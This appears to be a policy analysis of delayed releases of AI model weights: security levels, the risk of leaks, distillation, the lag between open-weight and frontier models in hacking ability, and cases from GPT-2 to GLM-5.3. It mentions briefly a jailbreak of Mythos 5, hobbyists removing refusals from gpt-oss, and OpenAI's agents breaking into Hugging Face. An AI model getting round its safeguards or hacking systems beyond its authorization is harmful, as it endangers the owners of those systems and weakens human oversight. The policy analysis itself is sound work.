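Two and a half years later, the leading American companies seem to be near the middle of the scale. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify this (Reuters, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, in The Jerusalem Post). But Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has examined how the two companies protect their models, said on the record that neither fully meets level 3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

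Anthropic objects that RAND made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. That is a fair complaint about the exact rating, but the company agrees with its critics on the main point. Anthropic said in its August report that its current safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws. It added that no other frontier developer meets that standard either.

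Reaching a higher security level would take time as well as money. Rosen told the Financial Times that companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees near sensitive information, all of which could slow their research. Barnett and colleagues rate the security of weights as only moderately ready, meaning it would still take significant effort to implement. Even governments struggle with attackers of this kind. The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaking into sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI.

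Governments have so far mostly asked for better security rather than required it. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks companies could do much more and should be required to. Rosen wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with companies. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, agree to protect their most capable models against non-state attackers and insiders, among others.

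A thief who broke into an AI company might also steal a method for breaking time locks. On 2 December the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other officials said in a joint statement that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. The discoveries are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they affect time locks. But Anthropic, OpenAI and six other companies responded by urging a move to post-quantum cryptography, which doesn't rely on the factoring and elliptic-curve problems that time-lock puzzles and tlock depend on.

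If a developer planning a delayed release has level 3 security, criminals and hobbyists should not be able to get the weights before the release date unless someone who already has a copy leaks it. A determined state might still be able to get them.

### How many people should have early access

Each early recipient can help with defense but is also another possible source of a leak. People who coordinate software security fixes face the same problem, since one recipient can break an embargo for all the others. Early access can have large benefits. Mozilla, for example, said it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

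The balance changes with the number of recipients, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a developer gives the weights to some organizations 90 days before publication, and each has a 1 percent chance (an invented figure) of leaking them publicly during that period, independently of the others. The third column gives the average time until a leak or the release date, whichever comes first, and the last column multiplies that time by the number of recipients.

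| Early recipients | Chance of a leak | Average days before the weights are public | Total days of early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 86 | about 860 |
| 40 | 33% | 74 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | 63% | 57 | about 5,700 |
| 400 | 98% | 22 | about 8,800 |

Going from 10 recipients to 40 more than triples the defenders' working time and shortens the delay by 12 days on average. Going from 100 to 400 increases working time by only about half and cuts the average delay from 57 days to 22. People outside the group lose the same days of protection and gain no early access. In practice, recipients also differ. The first ten might maintain software that billions of people use, while the four-hundredth might have little to repair and poor security.

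Lindner likewise argued that each addition to the group made Mythos Preview more likely to reach someone who shouldn't have it. Lindner estimated that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access. But a developer with few partners can still have tens of thousands of contractors, and the unauthorized users reportedly got in with help from someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor, not for one of the 40 companies.

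The calculation assumes that recipients get the weights themselves. Most defenders looking for flaws in their own software can use hosted access instead. If an account leaks, a few people can use the model until the developer closes the account. Barnett and colleagues put controlled access for a limited set of users in their highest readiness category, above security for the weights.

Some work requires more than chat access to a model. Testers may need to train away its refusals to find out what it could do after publication, and some organizations won't send confidential code to another company's servers. A developer can let testers do much of this work under supervision on its own machines, and give copies of the weights only to the few who can't work any other way. It can then give hundreds of defenders hosted access without increasing the number of people who could end the delay by leaking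 the weights.

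## Other routes to the same capability

A developer that prevents every leak and theft still controls only its own weights. Someone who wants a model's help to break into a company's network can use any model that is good enough, no matter who trained it.

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. Z.ai later published the weights of GLM-5.3, and a month after that, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that malicious actors now had access to models with similar abilities. As far as anyone knows, Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview's weights secure, but similar capabilities were in general circulation less than five months after the restricted release.

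### Waiting for a rival or training a model

The cheapest way for an attacker to get a substitute is to wait for another developer to publish one. The attacker then needs only the hardware to run it, or the money to rent some.

An organization with enough chips and skilled staff can instead train its own model, as several groups did in 2024 to reproduce AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structures. Catching up tends to cost less than getting there first, because training methods improve and the first developer has already shown that the goal is reachable. The research group Epoch AI scores Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, at 148 for general ability and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computation to train its model as OpenAI did, although it calls its figure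 for GPT-5 speculative.

Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, so outsiders could test it. A government that trained a model for its own hackers would probably keep it private, so public measurements would not include it.

### Distillation

A rival can also learn from the delayed model itself through distillation. It sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own weaker model to produce similar ones. This requires hosted access but not the weights, so a company that locks its weights for a year while selling hosted access leaves this route open throughout.

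On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it in talks that July as a standard technique.

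Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official said that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. This affects what delaying a release can achieve. If the official is right, American companies could lengthen the lag by limiting hosted access and catching customers who collect answers to train their own models. These measures would help less if distillation is only one of several factors, because rivals would keep improving without it.

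The public evidence doesn't settle the question. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June and disabled it worldwide for part of the time before Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July, so if the accusation is correct, Moonshot probably added Fable's answers late in training.

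The Decoder points out that Kimi K3 did much better on general tests than on hacking tests, as one would expect from distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, or more into the general tests that make headlines.

Some evidence also suggests that open-weight developers can catch up without distillation. In mid-2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched Anthropic's best closed model, and Epoch AI estimates that Meta had used more computation than Anthropic. In a more recent example, Z.ai could hardly have collected Mythos Preview's answers in bulk, because Anthropic had limited the model to selected partners, though other strong American models were on public sale. Distillation probably shortens the lag, but rivals would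 be unlikely to fall far behind without it.

### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by matching an open-weight model with a closed model that did about equally well on the same tests, then counting the time between their release dates.

Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models take to match frontier models in general ability, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Its October 2025 analysis, which went back to January 2023, found an average lag of 3.5 months, rounded to 3 in its headline, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely, from about 14 months for an open-weight model to match GPT-4 to no gap in mid-2024. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months.

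The UK's AISI measures hacking ability, which is more relevant to a developer that is delaying a model because hackers could do harm with it. In its July 2026 study, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could do the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 required ten or more years in the field. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

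AISI also tested the models on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack required 32 steps in order, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 completed as many steps as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's range of 4 to 7 months combines the two kinds of test. The earlier range of 6 to 10 months came from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

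AISI considers the network results weaker evidence, partly because it has only a few such networks. A model that gets stuck halfway may be poor at hacking, or it may lose track of a long plan. The open-weight models were also much cheaper, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

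The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs similar tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model's overall ability with that of GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, and its hacking ability with that of Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. CAISI had found a longer lag of about eight months in DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

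The government institutes UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot published its weights. They asked it to write attacks for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32 percent for Kimi K3, 24 percent for GLM-5.2 and 76 percent for the leading American models. The American models' attacks also allowed them to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3's never did. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

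That same month, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of website coding. Both accounts can be right, because building a web page and breaking into a browser are different skills.

Newer open-weight models are more capable. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assessed GLM-5.3 for Epoch in October. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared models' general ability on a public index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's latest model did about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses.

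| Source of the measurement | Skill | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | The best available since 2023 | 3.5 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best available, January to May | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
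| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| AISI, December 2026 | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

### Why the figures differ

Some of the variation comes from the rule for deciding when one model has matched another. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If Epoch required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, its estimate of the lag for early 2026 would rise from four months to six.

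Researchers also measure the lag at different times. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because nobody had published a better open-weight model since. Epoch's four-month figure averages the lag over every day of the period, so it includes these waits between releases.

The same choice may explain why the lag for GLM-5.3 looks long. In *The Epoch Brief* newsletter of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) compare GLM-5.3 with the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which means March or April. Counting instead to late August, when GLM-5.3's weights were released, gives a lag of about five months, close to the middle of AISI's range.

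In the first half of 2026, open-weight models trailed by 4 to 6 months on nine benchmarks with public questions, and by 8 to 10 months on eight benchmarks whose questions were at least partly private. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, or on very similar ones. Epoch gives this as one reason its estimates of the lag may be too short.

How GLM-5.2 compares with Claude Opus depends on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, CAISI found that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 scored 91 percent. On an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Opus 4.8 61. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, had a similar suspicion about Kimi K3,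 which he described in *Import AI 465* as brittle in a way that suggested tuning to the benchmarks.

Private tests can also exaggerate how far open-weight models lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where the models sometimes perform slightly worse. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimated open-weight models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

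Even with these corrections, the lag depends on the skill. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, it was about two months behind in general ability and about five months behind in hacking. A developer worried about hacking should plan around the longer figure. These measurements are not much use for judging the lag in help with biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities.

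All of these figures also give the age of abilities that open-weight models have already matched, while a developer planning a delay needs to know when someone will match its new model. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned in July that its figures couldn't be used to predict when open-weight models would follow. In December, AISI reported that the gap had broadly held. This is evidence that the lag is fairly stable, but it covers only one such jump.

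### The lag and the time an attacker needs

Some attackers could get a capability before a five-month lag is over. The researchers start counting the lag when a closed model becomes available, but its developer may have had that model, or a better one, for some time before that. A state that trains its own models, or steals someone else's, could have the capability before any open-weight model does.

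Other people wait longer than the measured lag. A criminal group has to download the substitute model, find machines that can run it and learn to use it. Someone with a single home computer has to wait for a smaller model, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts that wait at up to a year after the first closed model with similar performance.

An attacker may also settle for a model weaker than the best closed ones. Kimi K3 got about halfway through AISI's simulated network on average, but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes ten has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so repeated attempts would be riskier against a real company. Still, an attacker who goes after many poorly protected targets could start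 well before open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones.

### A 12-month delay with a lag of 4 to 7 months

Suppose a developer releases a model for hosted use on 1 January, promises to release the weights a year later, and keeps them perfectly secure until then. Other companies still publish open-weight models that match it after 4 to 7 months, the range AISI found for hacking.

The substitute becomes available between 1 May and 1 August. Anyone able to run it then has the capability, so the one-year delay holds these actors back for only 4 to 7 months. Extending the delay to two years would not lengthen that period.

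A three-month delay, by contrast, would keep the capability from the public for its full length, because it would end before the first substitute arrived. A six-month delay might not, since if the substitute took four months, the last two months of the delay would achieve nothing. If the substitute took seven months, the developer's own release would make the capability public a month earlier than the substitute would have.

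The developer can't know in January which of these will happen, but it can watch what its rivals publish and reconsider the delay when a rival matches its model. With a time lock, it could still shorten the delay, but it couldn't extend it if rivals turned out to be slow.

The last months of an overlong delay still have drawbacks. Researchers who want to study this particular model have to wait, and companies that would have run it on their own machines may adopt the rival's instead. If the rival took less care with safeguards, users could even end up with a less safe model than the one being withheld.

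### When the leading open-weight developer waits

In that example, other companies match the model and publish first. If the developer is instead ahead of everyone else who publishes weights, the public has no equally good model to download during the delay. The best open-weight model stays the same until the developer or someone else releases a better one.

In 2026 the lead in hacking ability alternated between two Chinese companies. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Moonshot planned to publish the stronger Kimi K3 on 27 July. GLM-5.3 followed on 28 August and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The gaps between these dates are 41, 32 and 68 days.

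Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. If it had held the model back for another year, Kimi K3 would have remained the best open model until Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived 68 days later, assuming Moonshot kept to the same schedule. The extra year would have held back the open frontier by a little over two months. How long a leader can hold back the open frontier depends on its lead over the next company willing to publish, which the lag between open and closed models doesn't measure.

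The next company may be further behind at other times. On Raschka's index of general ability, the best American open-weight model at the start of December was Amazon's Ergo. Amazon published it almost four weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it scored lower, 323 against 337. If Moonshot had withheld its weights until then, Ergo would not have replaced them. Raschka puts the American and Chinese leaders about three months apart, though another Chinese company could be closer to Moonshot than Amazon is.

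A leader's delay might also slow the companies behind it, because some of them build on published weights and would get those weights later. DeepSeek's release tiers could have a similar effect. If Moonshot waits, the strongest open-weight model available will be weaker than it would otherwise be, which makes DeepSeek's next model more likely to need extra review.

Moonshot and Z.ai compete for users who want the best model they can download, so whichever one delays its release gives the other a chance to take first place. A two-week delay adds little risk when a lead lasts one or two months. After a three-month delay, a company's model could already be second best by the time it published the weights. The few companies near the front could avoid this by agreeing to wait together, but then any one of them could gain by publishing early.

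## Staged releases of AI models since 2019

Developers have delayed or staged the release of a prominent model at least six times since 2019. The wait for the weights ranged from 11 days to almost nine months, and Anthropic has never published the weights of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Start of the wait | Release of the weights | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 |
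| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind) | 8 May 2024 | 11 November 2024, to academics on request | 187 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 11 July 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026 | None | – |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 14 |

Each count starts when the developer presented the model to the public, except the one for gpt-oss. That count starts on the day OpenAI postponed the release, because only the company's testers could use the model before it came out.

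### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a model that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. It released the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

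OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. It didn't claim to know of anyone planning this, and it called the decision an experiment.

During the nine months, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside researchers. A group at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized the largest model's text about 95 percent of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. Solaiman, whose gradient of release was described earlier, then worked at OpenAI and led its report on the project.

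Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found news stories written by different versions of GPT-2. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI cited the small difference between the top two as a reason to release the largest. Staging worked as intended here, since what OpenAI learned from one version helped it decide about the next.

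Others released models of similar size before OpenAI finished its staged release of GPT-2. On 22 August, two days after the third version came out, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published OpenGPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated that training it took about $50,000 of cloud computing. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger text generator. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a replication that summer but decided not to after talking to OpenAI and others. Because of OpenGPT-2, OpenAI's 264-day delay kept models of this size from the public for 189 days.

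OpenAI monitored online forums for misuse of GPT-2. It found people discussing how they might misuse the model but little sign that they were doing it, and in November 2019 it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Monitoring forums is a reasonable way to find amateurs but not a government's propaganda office, so the finding doesn't rule out quiet use by more capable groups.

Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making the work harder to reproduce. Other critics considered the delay a publicity stunt, helped by headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. The lack of visible misuse afterwards made the original warning look exaggerated, but OpenAI could hardly have known this in February. If every model a developer delays turns out to be harmful, the developer is probably delaying too few.

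### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, such as DNA and drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in the journal *Nature* on 8 May 2024 without publishing the code or weights. Scientists could use the model for noncommercial research through a free website, which limited daily predictions and did not accept most drug-like molecules.

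DeepMind had both safety and commercial reasons for the delay. It said it had consulted more than 50 experts about the model's risks, including biosecurity risks. It also wanted to protect Isomorphic's drug discovery business, which depended partly on having a better model than its competitors. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason contributed to the delay.

More than a thousand scientists signed a letter objecting that *Nature* had published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the code needed to check its results. Within a week of publication, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. On 11 November 2024, DeepMind published the code and began giving the weights to academics who applied for them. This widened access, but it wasn't an open release because companies still couldn't use the weights.

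There is no public sign that DeepMind ran a program of defensive work during the six months. Meanwhile, other groups used the paper's detailed description to build their own versions. The Chinese company Baidu presented HelixFold3 in August. On 9 September the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, whose weights anyone could download for noncommercial use. On a standard test of placing small molecules on proteins, Chai-1 succeeded 77 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for AlphaFold 3. Six days after DeepMind's release, researchers at MIT published Boltz-1, which companies could also use.

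A substitute for that kind of prediction arrived after 124 of the 187 days. The scientists who signed the letter had wanted DeepMind to share its code so that others wouldn't have to repeat the work, but several groups did repeat it. The delay also changed who controlled access, since a suspicious applicant whom DeepMind turned down could download Chai-1 instead.

No one has publicly connected AlphaFold 3 or its replications to a biological attack. Making a weapon requires much more than predicting a protein's shape, and the previous version, AlphaFold 2, had been open since 2021. If the biosecurity risk was already small, neither the delay nor the replications would have changed it much.

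### gpt-oss

In spring 2025 OpenAI announced that it would publish the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2. In June it pushed the date back to later in the summer. On 11 July, with the release planned for the following week, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it again and set no new date. Altman said the company needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and pointed out that nobody can take weights back once they are public. OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, 25 days later.

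In the most useful test, OpenAI tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible, since others could train away its refusals. OpenAI fine-tuned the model as a well-funded attacker might, training one version on difficult biology problems with access to a web browser and another on hacking competitions in which the model could write and run code.

Neither version reached the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy, which would have required much stronger precautions. Both did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was already on sale. The biology version did slightly better than other open-weight models on some tests, but OpenAI judged that it didn't advance the frontier much.

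It is unclear how much of this work OpenAI did during the 25 days and how much it had done before. The postponement is still a good example of conditional release, because the company could decide not to publish after seeing the results. A puzzle or a tlock file made in early July would have removed that option.

Moonshot published Kimi K2, an open-weight model much larger than gpt-oss, on the day Altman announced the postponement, and Chinese companies released several more open-weight models before August. These alternatives helped OpenAI justify the release, since it could compare gpt-oss with models that people already had. They also meant that the delay had little chance of denying anyone a general capability.

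Soon after the release, hobbyists were sharing versions with the refusals removed, as OpenAI had expected. No major incident has been publicly traced to gpt-oss. This is consistent with what OpenAI expected from its tests, but it doesn't show that the delay prevented harm, because the outcome might have been the same if OpenAI had released the models in July.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5

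Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. About 40 companies got early access through Project Glasswing, a program for finding flaws in important software. Fasano and colleagues describe it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic expected other developers' models to reach the same level soon and wanted defenders to have that capability first.

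In June the company followed it with Mythos 5, again for selected users, and Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for. The US export order described earlier then shut both down, leaving defenders without a tool meant to give them an advantage. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that the government and Anthropic disagreed about the seriousness of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. On 26 June, after about two weeks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted American organizations, including infrastructure operators, federal agencies and security companies. Many of these organizations were already in Glasswing.

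Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of the flaws in open-source software that it has found with its Claude models, including an early version of Mythos Preview, and reported to the software's maintainers. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about one in eight. The real number of fixes may be higher, because Anthropic may not hear about every one.

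The two totals measure different things, so they can't be added together or used to work out what share of the 10,000 has been fixed. The November figure also doesn't show how many patches existed by late August, when the release of GLM-5.3 made a similar capability downloadable. The Firefox fixes are clearer evidence, because Mozilla repaired the 271 flaws it found with Mythos Preview.

A partial substitute, GLM-5.2, appeared much sooner than GLM-5.3. Z.ai published it on 16 June, 70 days after the start of Glasswing. SecureWorld reported in a headline that it had matched Mythos at finding bugs, but it was much weaker at the later parts of an attack. CAISI found its general hacking skill equal only to that of Opus 4.6, a model two months older than Mythos Preview.

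Glasswing's defenders had 143 days, from 7 April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights, before an open-weight model caught up. Anthropic did not choose the length of this period, which depended on how quickly Z.ai improved its model and whether Z.ai decided to publish it.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot offered hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights 11 days later. It had announced an end-of-month release in advance but, as far as public accounts show, gave no safety reason for waiting. Companies sometimes sell access to a model for a few days before publishing the weights because the files aren't ready or because they want some paying customers first.

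Still, the UK's AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, used the time to test the model together. As described earlier, they found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models at turning flaws into working attacks. Defenders therefore learned roughly what to expect before anyone could download the weights. There seems to be no evidence that Moonshot would have held the model back if the results had been worse, or that anyone organized software repairs during those 11 days.

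GLM-5.2 was the nearest substitute, so for 11 days the wait did hold back a modest improvement.

### GLM-5.3 and its two-week hold

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. The model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. Z.ai wrote on its page for the model that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

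Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that rewarding the model for finding flaws unexpectedly made it much better at exploiting them too.

Three benchmarks give an idea of the change. In CyberGym, a model receives a program with a known flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws on which the government institutes had tested Kimi K3, goes further, as Cornelißen explains, by giving credit for 16 achievements on the way from a simple crash to control of the program. ExploitGym has 869 tasks involving ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel.

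| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, percent | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench, percent | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in "2 hours" | 29 | 36 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in "6 hours" | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

These figures come from Z.ai, which attributes the CyberGym and ExploitBench scores in the Anthropic column to Fable 5, the version for the general public. DeepLearning.AI's article attributes the same scores to Mythos 5, the restricted model. Given Anthropic's filters on hacking requests, the ExploitBench score of 78 percent looks more like Mythos 5's.

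GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym means little. It beat the Anthropic model by 0.7 points, or about ten tasks out of 1,507, in a single run. CyberGym also tests whether a model can trigger known flaws, which is easier than discovering new ones. The exploitation tests are better evidence of what worried Z.ai. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench and solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks, but remained well behind the American models on both.

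In a later article, Cornelißen notes that Z.ai adjusted the ExploitGym time limits for how fast each model produces text, so the hours aren't clock hours. Cornelißen also notes that Z.ai didn't list the American models among those it had tested itself, so their ExploitGym scores presumably come from elsewhere. The comparison between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which Z.ai tested, is therefore more reliable than the comparison with Mythos 5.

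Z.ai said that it would use the two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. The reporters Baptista and Chen describe systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's actions, as well as training to refuse malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is built into the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once the weights were public.

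The hold applied only to the weights. Ordinary customers could already pay to use GLM-5.3 through a subscription or Z.ai's API, while selected security partners worked with it in controlled environments. An attacker could therefore try to misuse the hosted version from the first day.

Z.ai presented the eventual release as good for defenders. It argued that small security teams and open-source maintainers should have tools as good as those Anthropic was reserving for selected partners. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. A recent case supported its argument. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models because safeguards prevented the American models from helping.

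On 17 August, three days into the hold, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's announcement and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI was an awkward source for the warning because it competes with Z.ai and because its agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before, but neither fact makes the warning wrong.

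No open-weight model matched GLM-5.3's exploitation scores during the two weeks. Among those with a published ExploitGym result measured by Z.ai, Kimi K3 came closest, apart from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Kimi K3 solved about a third as many tasks as GLM-5.3 within the shorter limit. So while it lasted, the hold probably kept a real improvement in hacking ability from people who needed the weights.

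### Z.ai's ledger of flaws

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it also opened a public ledger of software flaws that people had found using its GLM models. The ledger gives the number of flaws but temporarily withholds the details of most of them. Such embargoes are usually meant to let maintainers fix a flaw before attackers learn about it.

Cornelißen read the ledger on 18 August, four days into the hold. It contained 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and Z.ai rated 1,097 of them critical or high in severity. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the flaws and kept the other 2,383 under embargo.

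Maintainers may have fixed some of the 2,383 flaws while the details remained secret, to give users time to install the update. Some of the 53 disclosed flaws may still be unfixed.

The ledger also provides little evidence of what the two weeks achieved. It already held more than 2,400 flaws on the first day, according to Axios, so at most a few dozen were added by 18 August. Nearly all the flaws were found before the hold began, some perhaps with GLM-5.2 or earlier models. Outside organizations submitted many of them, including 1,364 from the security company Clouditera and 325 from a laboratory at Tsinghua University.

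The most important figure is how many of the flaws maintainers had fixed by the time the weights came out, but nobody seems to have published a count for that day. The last available figures are from ten days earlier, when Z.ai and the maintainers had disclosed 53 flaws in total. They would have had to disclose about 238 a day to finish the rest of the ledger by 28 August, so most of the embargoes were very probably still in force when the weights appeared.

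After that, the embargo gave only limited protection against attackers finding those flaws. It kept the written reports secret, but the software was open source, and anyone could now use GLM-5.3 to search the same code. An attacker would still have to find the right part of a large project and check the model's suggestions, but would have a tool at least as good as those used to find the flaws originally.

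### After the GLM-5.3 weights came out

Accounts differ on when the hold ended. In a later article, Cornelißen dates the release to 25 August, three days ahead of schedule, but Z.ai's own post about the release supports 28 August, exactly two weeks after the announcement. The earlier date may be when Z.ai created the page for the files, a few days before it let people download them.

Alongside the full GLM-5.3 model, Z.ai published GLM-5.3-Flash, which is less than half the size. By 2 September, people had downloaded the full model 94,403 times and Flash 441,348 times. Under an unusual condition in the full model's license, a company that sells access to models and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. This condition covers the largest cloud companies, which have their own security departments, but does not restrict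 criminal groups.

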